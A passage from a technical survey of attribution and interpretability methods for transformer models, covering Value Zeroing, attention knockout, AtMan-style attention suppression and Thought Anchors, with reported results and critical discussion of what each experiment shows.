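
For the output test, Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced a cue's value vector with the corresponding one from a gender-swapped copy of the text, then measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Like Value Zeroing, this keeps the attention pattern fixed, but it replaces the value vector with one that carries the opposite gender information instead of with zeros.

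The output test's results mostly matched those of Value Zeroing, with the first cue mattering most for BERT and the later ones for GPT-2. When GPT-2 had only two cues, however, usually a first name and a surname, replacing the first had the larger effect. Amirzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because a surname does not indicate gender. If so, a surname can contribute a good deal to a representation without helping the model choose the pronoun.

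Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied a similar check to speech recognition in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. They used the fact that "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same in French, so a model has to rely on the word before, "le" or "les", to spell them correctly. They selected 1,000 recordings that all five of their models had transcribed correctly. Because a spoken word covers about 19 audio frames on average, they zeroed the values of all its frames together.

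In XLSR-53, an encoder-only model, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15 of 24. Whisper has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. In Whisper-medium, the cue contributed little in most encoder layers but a great deal in the decoder, where the model could use the "les" it had just written. The same models with random weights showed no such peaks.

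Mohebbi and colleagues then silenced the cue in the recording, which greatly reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the correct spelling but had little effect on Whisper's. Replacing the written cue in Whisper's decoder with an unknown-word token did reduce its confidence. These results support Value Zeroing more strongly than the correlations for BERT do, because the effects matched where Value Zeroing had indicated each kind of model used the cue.

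### A comparison in machine translation

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, judged eight methods by how useful their scores were to another model. They used each method to compute a map of scores between source and target words from two trained translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. They then trained a new model from scratch with these maps built into its attention. Multiplying the attention scores in the encoder by the map worked best. The table shows the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The gradient column gives the best of the six gradient-based methods.

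| Source of the maps | Translation into English from | No map | Best gradient method | Raw attention | Value Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT | German | 25.8 | 37.7 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Marian-MT | French | 27.0 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Marian-MT | Arabic | 40.7 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| mBART | German | 26.1 | 32.2 | 39.0 | 51.4 |
| mBART | French | 27.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| mBART | Arabic | 40.7 | 59.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 |

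These gains are so large because the maps contain information about the correct translation. The researchers computed them from the reference and gave them to the new model during testing as well as training. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the numbers only to compare methods. But a map can contain a lot of information about the translation without reflecting how the original model produced it. Raw attention, which did worse than random on BERT's grammar sentences, matches or beats Value Zeroing here in two of the six rows.

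The result also depends on where the researchers insert the maps. When they inserted the Marian-MT maps into the cross-attention, which gives the decoder access to the source sentence, Value Zeroing changed BLEU by between −4.8 and +2.1 points. They averaged the Value Zeroing scores over the layers, so the comparison does not test rollout.

### Results on decoder-only models

Most current language models are decoder-only, and the evidence for Value Zeroing in them is mixed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared it with other methods on Llama and Mistral models. In their main test, they kept each input word with a probability that depended on its score, set the other words' vectors to zero, and measured how far the next-token distribution moved. A method that gives most words high scores would otherwise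 keep more of the text, so they first rescaled the scores to make every method keep the same expected number of words.

Sufficiency is measured by keeping the high-scoring words and comprehensiveness by removing them, and higher is better for both. On Llama-3.1-70B, raw attention had the best average sufficiency at 0.619, compared with 0.593 for Value Zeroing and 0.510 for random scores. Value Zeroing's average comprehensiveness was 0.378, almost the same as the 0.377 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was slightly below random on one of the two smaller models (0.766 against 0.779) and slightly above on the other (0.516 against 0.499).

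Value Zeroing did better when only its ranking of the words mattered. Huang and Chan deleted words from the highest-ranked down, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the label flipped. Averaged over all steps and three datasets, the flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.286 with Value Zeroing, 0.276 with raw attention and 0.231 with a random order. For Mistral-7B, raw attention had the higher rate, 0.302 against 0.283. Value Zeroing's ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than the relative sizes of its scores.

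The original definition of Value Zeroing measures how far a representation moves within a layer. Huang and Chan write that the method directly measures the effect on the model's prediction, and that in theory no method should beat it in a deletion test based on probabilities, but this does not follow from the definition. Deleting a word from the input also changes the attention weights, which Value Zeroing deliberately keeps fixed. The method is also slow, taking 45 seconds to score one film review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.3 seconds for raw attention.

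A newer measure avoids the reruns. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, extend the attention norm by taking the direction of each value vector into account:

contribution of j = aⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖z‖) × cos(vⱼ, z)

Here z is the attention output, and vⱼ is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The contributions to one output sum to 1, and a negative contribution means the token opposes z. For the three tokens in the earlier table, the contributions are 0.16, 0.62 and 0.22.

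To test contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed the value vectors of the tokens each measure ranked highest, in every layer, and recorded the rise in perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts a text. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, perplexity rose most when the tokens were chosen by contribution weights, less with the length-based measures, and least with raw attention. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length did. The test favours measures that predict the effect of zeroing values, and it excluded attention sinks, whose removal would have distorted the comparison.

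In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, gradually shrinking the first token's value vector to zero in the layers where that token acts as a sink steadily raised perplexity, even though the vector is already short. On average, the vector points slightly away from the other tokens' values, with a cosine of about −0.2, so it cancels part of what they add to the output. Value Zeroing would give this token a positive score like any other, because cosine distance doesn't show whether a token adds content or cancels it.

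## Attention knockout: tracing where information moves between tokens

Unlike Value Zeroing, which measures changes in a token's representation, attention knockout measures changes in the model's answer. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method for language models, stop one position from attending to another in some layers and record how the answer's probability changes. Repeating this at every depth gives a curve that indicates where in the network the answer depended on that connection.

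Only attention moves information between positions, so information from an earlier word must cross an attention edge in at least one layer to reach the last token. An attention edge is the link from one token's query to another token's key and value.

### One query, step by step

The query "Beats Music is owned by" has a subject, "Beats Music", and a relation, which the other words express. The model predicts the next token from the last position, here "by", and the correct answer is "Apple". If each word is one token, the procedure runs as follows:

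1. Run the model normally and note the probability of "Apple".
2. Choose which positions to hide from "by": the subject ("Beats" and "Music"), the other words ("is" and "owned"), or "by" itself.
3. Choose a window of layers, for example layers 26 to 34 of GPT-2's 48. In every head of those layers, set the attention scores from "by" to the hidden positions to minus infinity, which zeroes their weights and renormalises the rest.
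4. Run the model again and compute the relative change in the probability of "Apple".
5. Slide the window along by one layer and repeat until it has crossed the whole network.

relative change = (probability with the block − normal probability) / normal probability

The change is relative, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.050 to 0.020 both count as −60 per cent. The block applies only to "by" and only within the window of layers, so "owned" can still attend to "Music" in those layers, and "by" can attend to everything in the others.

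### What the curves showed in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues took their queries from CounterFact, a dataset of facts in this form, and kept only those the model answered correctly. This left 1,209 queries for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The windows covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject later. The subject mattered in the same range of layers whether it appeared at the start of the sentence or later.

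Most of the subject's effect came from its final token. In GPT-2, hiding every subject token except the last typically left the prediction intact, while hiding the last token, alone or with others, typically cut the probability by 50 to 100 per cent. This is expected under causal masking, since "Music" can attend to "Beats" but not the other way round.

Part of the 60 per cent fall is unrelated to the subject's content. Hiding the first token of the text substantially damaged the prediction whatever the token was, and in "Beats Music is owned by" the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position visible, the largest fall for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. For the other words in GPT-J, a steady fall of about 20 per cent across layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5 per cent. The two peaks stayed in the same order, but their heights depend on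 how the experimenter treats the first token. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a variant that always leaves it visible.

From these and other results, Geva and colleagues inferred a three-step process. Early layers enrich the subject's last position with facts about the subject, the relation reaches the last position of the query, and upper attention layers then extract the matching fact. The knockout curves support only the timing and the existence of a direct route. They don't show what information moves along that route, so the rest of the account needed separate experiments.

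| Inference | Experiment | Result in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early feed-forward sublayers supply facts about the subject | Zero the updates of ten consecutive sublayers at the subject's last token | The share of related tokens at layer 40 falls by about 88 per cent, against less than 30 for attention sublayers |
| Attention brings the answer to the last position | Check whether the top token of any attention update is the final answer | True in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of queries, and for 30.2 per cent with the subject hidden |
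| Attention selects the answer from many stored facts | Find the answer's rank in the subject's representation just before | Average rank of about 1,000, against first place in the attention update |
| Extraction needs the enriched subject | Feed the attention layers the subject's representation from an earlier layer | Extraction falls by up to 50 per cent |

For "Beats Music", one component of a feed-forward update at layer 20 already favoured "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". This fits the account, though reading vocabulary tokens from an internal vector is approximate, especially in early layers. The account is also incomplete, because in nearly a third of the queries no attention update had the answer as its top token.

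### Why a window, and how wide

Blocking attention in a single layer often does little, because much the same information is available at the next layer. The residual connection makes the representation of "Music" change only gradually from layer to layer, so if "by" cannot attend to it at layer 30, it can attend to a similar vector at layer 31. In GPT-2, hiding the relation words in one layer at a time did not significantly change the probability, but hiding them across nine-layer windows cut it by more than a third.

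Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Apart from that one case, both peaks appeared at every width and grew as the windows widened. Some of the growth reflects general disruption, since blocking the last token's attention to half the sentence for 21 layers makes any sensible prediction difficult.

Wide windows also make it harder to tell which layer matters. If only layer 30 mattered, every nine-layer window centred between layers 26 and 34 would include it, and the curve would show a trough nine layers wide. With a 21-layer window, the trough would run from layer 20 to layer 40. A trough in a published curve therefore indicates a range of layers.

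The width of the knockout window should be judged relative to the model's depth. Nine layers of 48 and five of 28 are both a little under a fifth. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) used nine layers throughout, which covered 37.5 per cent of its smallest models. Knockout appeared to harm those models far more than the large ones, possibly because of the window. The choice can matter less over a narrower range of widths. In *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which uses three layers by default, widening the window changed the values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B slightly and did not change the conclusions.

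Any mask disturbs the computation, so a fall in probability should be compared with the effects of other masks in the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model chooses between named and described options, does this by separately blocking the edges from an option's marker to its own name, its description, the question and the other options, in windows of four layers. If only one of these masks changes the choice, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

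Relative measures, such as the relative loss of Li and colleagues, also make confident models look more sensitive. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the change in log-probability as a percentage of the original log-probability's magnitude. A fall from −0.1 to −0.3 counts as −200 per cent and a fall from −1.0 to −1.2 as −20 per cent, although both reduce the probability by the same factor.

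### Leakage through relay tokens

Blocking an edge doesn't remove information that has already travelled by another route, as when "acting" picked up information from "superb" in the film review. Here "owned" can relay information from "Music" to "by". Geva and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation and give it as their reason for blocking a range of layers. But a wider range only blocks the direct route in more layers. Information can still reach "by" through "owned" even if "by" can't attend to "Music" in any layer.

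A large drop therefore shows that the direct connection mattered under the conditions of the experiment, but a small drop doesn't rule out that the model used the source.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) applied attention knockout to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that processes an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. They asked it 250 yes/no questions, placing the question either before or after the image. In all 36 layers, they stopped the answer position (the last token of the prompt) from attending to the question, to the image, or to a random stretch of text of the same length.

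When the question came after the image, hiding the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent, and hiding the image had no effect. When the question came first, hiding the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and hiding the question raised it by 0.4. Hiding random stretches never changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points.

Abhinandan and colleagues explain why accuracy fell by only 5.6 points when they blocked attention from the answer position to the question. Every other position could still attend to the question, and the tokens between it and the answer position (punctuation and the closing instruction to answer yes or no) had absorbed some of its content. The 5.6 points therefore measure what direct attention to the question adds to whatever these tokens already supply. The intact model was also not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing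 on balanced yes/no questions, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude from the +0.4 result that the answer position barely reads a question that comes before the image. But their measurements also show that such a question changes the image tokens. The average cosine similarity between the image's representation in the prompt and its representation when shown alone was 0.86 with the question first and 0.91 with the question last. The image tokens could therefore carry information about the question to the answer position, and some of the 9.6 points lost by hiding the image may be due to losing that information.

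An experimenter can also try to close the indirect routes, in one of two ways. The first is to stop the relays from attending to the source. In a causal model, blocking attention to the question from every later position in every layer leaves no route from the question to the answer. If the model still gives the answer, it could produce it without the question. Otherwise, the experiment has measured the question's total effect, much as deleting it from the prompt would, without showing the routes that the method was meant to trace.

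The second way is to stop the answer position from attending to the relays. This also removes everything else they carry, such as the instruction to answer yes or no, so a fall in accuracy can't be attributed specifically to losing the question. Abhinandan and colleagues ran a broader block that included the tokens downstream of the question. With the question first, hiding the image this way lowered accuracy by 20.4 points, more than twice the loss from blocking the direct edge. They found the results less clean and use them only as supporting evidence.

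*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes by blocking each one separately in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy on photographs, in percentage points.

| Task | Last token cannot attend to image | Text tokens cannot attend to image | Last token cannot attend to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
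| Give the relation between two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Locate an object | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

A second experiment shows that the model does use the direct route from the image to the last token, although these numbers alone make it look unused. Salazar and colleagues replaced the text tokens' representations with those from a run on a different image, so that text and image supported different answers. For spatial relations, the model followed the text 91.4 per cent of the time. For naming objects, it followed the image 96.7 per cent of the time, so it normally reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens.

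Blocking that route did no harm because the text tokens held the information too. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and inserted text representations from a run with the real image, the model still named 81.9 per cent of the objects correctly. They conclude that a knockout tests whether a model needs a route, while exchanging representations tests whether it uses it. (Later layers can also compensate for a missing part, which is a separate problem from leakage.)

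The last column illustrates how hard it is to block every relay. Relations depend heavily on the text tokens, yet hiding those tokens from the last position caused a drop of only 1.5 points. The block did not cover special tokens, such as those that mark the prompt's structure, and Salazar and colleagues suspect that visual information passed through them. Or the model may have switched to the direct route.

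### Other language models

Endy and colleagues applied attention knockout to Mamba, a family of language models without softmax attention. A Mamba layer passes a running state from token to token. The influence of an earlier token j on a later token i is the product of how strongly j enters the state, how much of it remains at i, and how strongly i reads the state. Setting this product to zero for one pair of tokens is equivalent to blocking an attention edge. Because there is no softmax, the other tokens' influence doesn't increase to compensate.

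They tested 672 facts that all their main models answered correctly, with GPT-2 for comparison. In every model, hiding the subject from the last token in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer. The other curves differed:

- GPT-2 depended on the relation words in very early layers, the Mamba models in late ones.
- Hiding the first token did marked damage in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models, which fits the idea that the effect comes from renormalisation.
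- In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to almost 1, however low it had been before.

Endy and colleagues do not explain the last result. It is a reason not to assume that every curve shows where useful information moves, since removing a connection can also remove something that was suppressing the answer.

The subject's enrichment may also differ between transformers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 correctly answered facts in each experiment. They used a coarser intervention than attention knockout, zeroing the whole attention update or the whole feed-forward update at the subject's last token for five consecutive layers. They then measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens still related to the subject.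 Early feed-forward sublayers mattered most in GPT models, as Geva and colleagues had found, but early attention sublayers mattered more in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size.

That DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the two results are hardly independent. The conclusion also depends on the intervention. Choe and colleagues found a minimal effect in both models when they replaced the early attention outputs with outputs from a run on a corrupted subject instead of zeroing them. They believe this replacement failed to suppress the attention sublayers properly.

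### Images and sound

Researchers often apply knockouts to models that process images, video or sound, partly because the tokens fall into obvious groups. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni on multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They blocked attention in seven-layer windows on questions the model had answered correctly, and found that video and audio information reached the question's tokens in the middle layers, then moved from there to the last token in later layers. The model used both sound and video for questions that depended on exact speech, and mainly video for others.

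In the same model, the last token's attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high to the end, but it went to a few attention sinks. Hiding the video from the last token in those final layers left accuracy unchanged at 42.24 per cent, and hiding video and audio from all text tokens gave 42.52 per cent. The second result is stronger evidence than most null results because the wider block also covers the text tokens that could have passed video information to the last token within those layers. The final layers therefore don't need to attend to the video again, though the text tokens already contain information from it that they picked up in earlier layers.

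How long a model relies on the image also depends on what it has already written. In counting experiments with step-by-step reasoning, Osaka and colleagues blocked attention to the image from different points in the answer. Blocking from the 32nd token reduced performance about two thirds as much as blocking from the first, and blocking from the 64th reduced it only slightly. Supplying a list of the objects with their colours eliminated the loss, but the same list without the colours did not.

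They then timed the block according to what the model had written so far. Blocking attention to the image before the model had written the first relevant colour reduced accuracy, but blocking it once the text contained the colours needed for the count had no observed effect. To check that the early loss was more than general disruption, they replaced the image's stored keys and values with those of an image with a different count. This pushed answers towards the other image's count only when it was done before the colours appeared in the text. The model may therefore rely on the written colours instead of the image once they appear, although it might also have settled on its answer by then.

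Knockouts can repair errors as well as cause them. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added five irrelevant images to questions about a single picture. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 percentage points across three models and five benchmarks, compared with 3.2 for black images of the same size. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. They then blocked various attention edges in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers, and counted how many of 2,323 distraction failures each knockout repaired and how many of 4,118 correct answers it spoiled.

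| Block | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No token can attend to the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| Text tokens cannot attend to the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Only the answer token cannot attend to them | 3% | 2% |
| Image tokens cannot attend to anything before their image | 10% | 57% |

In these layers, the irrelevant images influenced the answer through the text tokens, and the question tokens passed on the misleading information. Cutting only the direct edge from these images to the answer token repaired 3 per cent of the failures, a result that on its own might wrongly suggest the images were harmless. The comparison with the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because that mask also cuts the relevant image off from the text before it.

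### Robot control

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied knockouts to two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran 200 simulated episodes in each of four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark. The table shows success rates in per cent. Each knockout hides either the text or the image from the tokens that generate the action, in every layer.

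| Model | Hidden from action tokens | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

While generating an action, π0.5 depends almost entirely on the image, whereas OpenVLA needs the text and, to a varying degree, the image. π0.5 may still use the instruction through its image tokens, which exchange information with the text tokens before the action begins.

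"Text" also includes the start-of-text and newline tokens, which contain no instruction. Hiding all the text tokens lowered π0.5's average over the four sets by about 14 points, but hiding only the instruction tokens lowered it by 1.3, so most of the loss probably came from the other tokens. In OpenVLA, hiding the newline token caused a drop of only 0.4 points.

Shi and colleagues also blocked edges at different depths. Hiding the image from π0.5's action tokens at the most vulnerable layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4 per cent, which they describe as a narrow bottleneck. OpenVLA's success fell to zero when they blocked edges at any of several depths, and they infer that it distributes the critical information more broadly. But spare copies of the information should have made each block less harmful. The collapses suggest that OpenVLA needs the connection at several depths in turn, or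 that it is easily disrupted by masking.

A total collapse under attention knockout may not mean that the model lacks information it needs. When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and text tokens from attending to each other before the action began, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5 per cent to zero. When they also hid the text from the action tokens, success rose to 71.5 per cent. The action tokens could evidently function without the exchange between image and text, so the altered text probably caused the initial collapse.

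## Scoring prompt tokens and reasoning steps by suppressing attention

A knockout over a window of layers shows at what depth an answer depends on a connection. People who only want to know which parts of a prompt mattered can instead suppress attention to one token or passage in every layer and measure how much less likely the model's text becomes.

A language model can score an existing answer without generating new text. In a single forward pass over the prompt and answer, it computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The logarithms of the answer tokens' probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. An experimenter can therefore suppress attention to part of the prompt and score the same answer again.

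### One pass per token

AtMan, the method of Deiseroth and colleagues, does this for each prompt token in turn:

importance of token i = loss with i suppressed − normal loss

The loss is the negative log-probability of the target text, averaged over its tokens. To suppress a token, the method multiplies its attention scores by 1 − f = 0.1, where the suppression factor f is fixed at 0.9. As with occlusion, a text of n tokens takes n + 1 passes.

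In one example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". Without suppression, the loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18. Suppressing attention to "burgers" gives the highest score, 14.2. Whether that score is the new loss or the increase in loss, the probability of "fries" fell by a factor of more than 200,000.

A negative f amplifies a token instead of suppressing it. With a prompt about both soccer and math, Deiseroth and colleagues could steer the continuation towards or away from either subject. Suppressing attention in only one layer gave worse explanations of images than suppressing it in all layers, although the later half had more influence than the earlier half.

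Long prompts require many passes, but an experimenter can reduce the number by suppressing a whole phrase at once. Deiseroth and colleagues split an employment contract of about 500 tokens into about 50 chunks, so each question about it took about 50 passes. In their tests, a gradient-based method needed more than twice the memory of a normal forward pass, while AtMan needed hardly any extra. But AtMan was slower, taking one to three seconds of computing time to score the 144 tokens of an image, roughly ten times as long as the gradient-based method.

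### Suppressing similar tokens together

Suppressing one token often fails when other tokens carry the same information. Images are the obvious case, because a model cuts them into patches and a panda covers many of them. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore suppress similar patches together. They compare the patches' vectors at the input to the first layer and multiply the scores of each patch k by

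1 − 0.9 × similarity(i, k), if the similarity is at least 0.7, and otherwise 1

where i is the patch under test and the similarity is the cosine. Patch i itself gets a factor of 0.1, a patch with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.28, and a patch with a similarity of 0.6 keeps its scores. Without this step, the method only occasionally highlighted the right object and often marked a patch at the edge of the image.

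The AtMan paper tests its method on two tasks for which people had marked the right answer. In the first, GPT-J answered questions about short passages from SQuAD, and the marked answer was a span of the passage. In the second, the vision-language model MAGMA completed the sentence "This is a picture of" for images from OpenImages, and the labels were outlines of the objects. Precision is the share of a method's total score that falls on the marked tokens. Recall is the average score of the marked tokens relative to the highest score in the input. Both are given as percentages.

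| Method | Precision on SQuAD | Precision on OpenImages | Recall on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| Chefer | 72.7 | 58.3 | 11.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 | 10.8 |

Chefer, named after its first author, combines attention weights with gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Input × Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient.

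The two precision columns have different baselines. The marked answer in SQuAD averages 3.4 tokens out of about 153, so a method that gave every token the same score would have a precision of about 2 per cent. On OpenImages the outlines cover 56 per cent of the average image, so equal scores would give a precision of 56 per cent. AtMan's 65.5 is therefore a modest improvement on the baseline, and Chefer's 58.3 is barely above it.

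Both tests also measure agreement with people, so they assess plausibility rather than faithfulness. Deiseroth and colleagues chose simple retrieval tasks to narrow the gap between the two, since a model that answers from a passage presumably relies on the part that contains the answer. This assumption is reasonable for SQuAD but weaker for photographs, where a model may recognise an animal from its face alone or from its surroundings.

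### Partial suppression and negative scores

Deiseroth and colleagues report that partially suppressing tokens always gave better explanations than masking them completely. Their evidence is one comparison of settings on a sample of OpenImages, and it is hard to interpret. The masked version hid single tokens, while the best settings also suppressed similar ones, so the improvement may not come from partial suppression. They also describe the masking as a multiplication, and multiplying an attention score by 0 doesn't remove a token. The comparison supports suppressing similar patches together, but it doesn't establish that weakening a token gives a more accurate importance score than removing it.

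The paper gives no special treatment to negative attention scores, although multiplying them by 0.1 strengthens the token that the method is meant to suppress. Its one precaution against a change of sign concerns the cosine similarities. An appendix does discuss a variant that avoids the problem by adding the logarithm of a factor c to the score. This multiplies the token's exponential by c, so its attention weight a becomes

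c × a / (1 − a + c × a)

which is smaller than a whenever c is below 1. With two tokens whose scores are −2 and 0, a factor of 0.1 now cuts the first token's weight from 0.12 to 0.013, where plain multiplication raised it to 0.45. In their tests, the variant did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed single tokens and slightly worse when they suppressed similar tokens together.

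Aleph Alpha, the company where three of AtMan's designers worked, made the additive version the default in its software. According to the documentation of its *aleph_alpha_client* package, the alternative setting subtracts the lowest score from every score before multiplying, so that none is negative. This also prevents an accidental increase, but the lowest score becomes 0 and multiplying doesn't change it, so that token keeps its weight.

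A token's importance score can also be negative, which means the token made the completion less likely. In one of Aleph Alpha's examples, the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is" leads to "cheese", and "French" has the highest score, 1.214. In another, the speaker is "French and a programmer", the completion is "pizza", and "French" scores −1.025. Suppressing "French" in that prompt made "pizza" almost three times as likely.

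### Hiding one sentence of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each step becomes input for the next. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) extends AtMan to this reasoning by learning an additive attention mask that identifies the reasoning tokens crucial to the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines which earlier sentences each later sentence depends on.

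They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they generated one trace that reached the right answer and one that did not. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

To test a sentence, they stop every later token from attending to it, in all heads and layers, and leave the text of the trace as it was. At each later token they compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. The effect of sentence i on a later sentence j is then

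average of log KL(token t) over the tokens t of sentence j

Taking the logarithm first keeps a few very large divergences from dominating the average. One pass with a sentence hidden gives that sentence's effect on all later sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues describe these as direct effects. The effects are direct with respect to the text, because the wording of the sentences in between is fixed. Inside the network, they also include any influence that would have passed through those sentences.

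The main example is a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first answers 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. It then converts the number to decimal, 419,430, and gets 19. After checking the conversion, it explains that the first answer wrongly counted the leading zero in the first digit's binary form. The largest effects in the matrix fit this sequence. Sentence 12, which proposes rechecking the answer of 20, strongly affects sentence 43, which identifies the conflict, and sentence 66, which resolves it. Sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affects sentences 46 and 59, where the model starts and finishes checking that value. These links make sense to a reader, but one convincing example can't show that the matrix is accurate in general.

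### Comparing suppression with resampling

For a check that does not involve editing attention, Bogdan and colleagues let the model write the rest of the trace again. They cut the trace just before a sentence, generate 100 continuations, and compare them with 100 continuations that keep the sentence. A new first sentence counts as different only if its meaning is far enough from the original, with a cosine similarity below about 0.8 between the two sentences' vectors. For a later sentence L, the importance of sentence i is

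P(L appears, given sentence i) − P(L appears, given a different sentence in place of i)

where "appears" allows for different wording. The scores from suppression and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. The mean rank correlation was 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.27), rising to 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) for sentences fewer than five apart.

Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. The correlations are better than chance, but a rank correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Some of that agreement may arise simply from distance, if both methods tend to score neighbouring sentences higher. The result supports using suppression to generate hypotheses about which steps depend on each other, but it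 is too weak to justify trusting any single entry in the matrix.

Resampling can detect that a sentence changed the course of the reasoning, which suppression can't. In sentence 13 of the binary-digits trace, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal. When other sentences took its place, the model reached the right answer much less often. Suppression can easily underrate such a step because the later sentences that carry out the conversion are already in the text, and the model can predict their words from each other even if it can't attend to the plan. Across the traces, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence on the final answer under resampling than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

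Conversely, a later sentence may copy its number directly from an intermediate result that the model would have reached another way. Resampling then assigns that result little importance for the outcome, while suppression detects the copying.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. They warn that suppression makes the model process out-of-distribution information, and that several earlier sentences may each be enough to produce a later one. They also did not formally study how the model corrects its errors.

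Most follow-up work has used resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* applies it to legal reasoning, and *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. No one seems to have independently replicated the correlation with suppression.

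### Learning to predict removals from attention weights

AtMan and sentence suppression both need new passes for every text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which does most of the computation once, by training a small model to predict the effects of removals. AT2 builds on ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024).

ContextCite explains one generated text at a time. The experimenter divides the context into sources, such as sentences, and removes a random half of them, on average. The language model then scores its original answer again without them. After 32 to 256 such removals, the experimenter fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the language model's behaviour:

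predicted score of the answer = constant + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not, and the fitted wᵢ is that source's importance. The sum predicts the logit of the answer's probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than p itself, because the logit has no upper or lower limit. The fit also pushes small coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sources.

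Removing random sets of sources is close to LIME, and it treats repetition differently from removing one source at a time. If two passages both contain the answer, removing either alone changes nothing. With random removals, the other passage is also missing half the time, so both get some credit.

AT2 replaces the separate fit for each text with a formula that works across texts:

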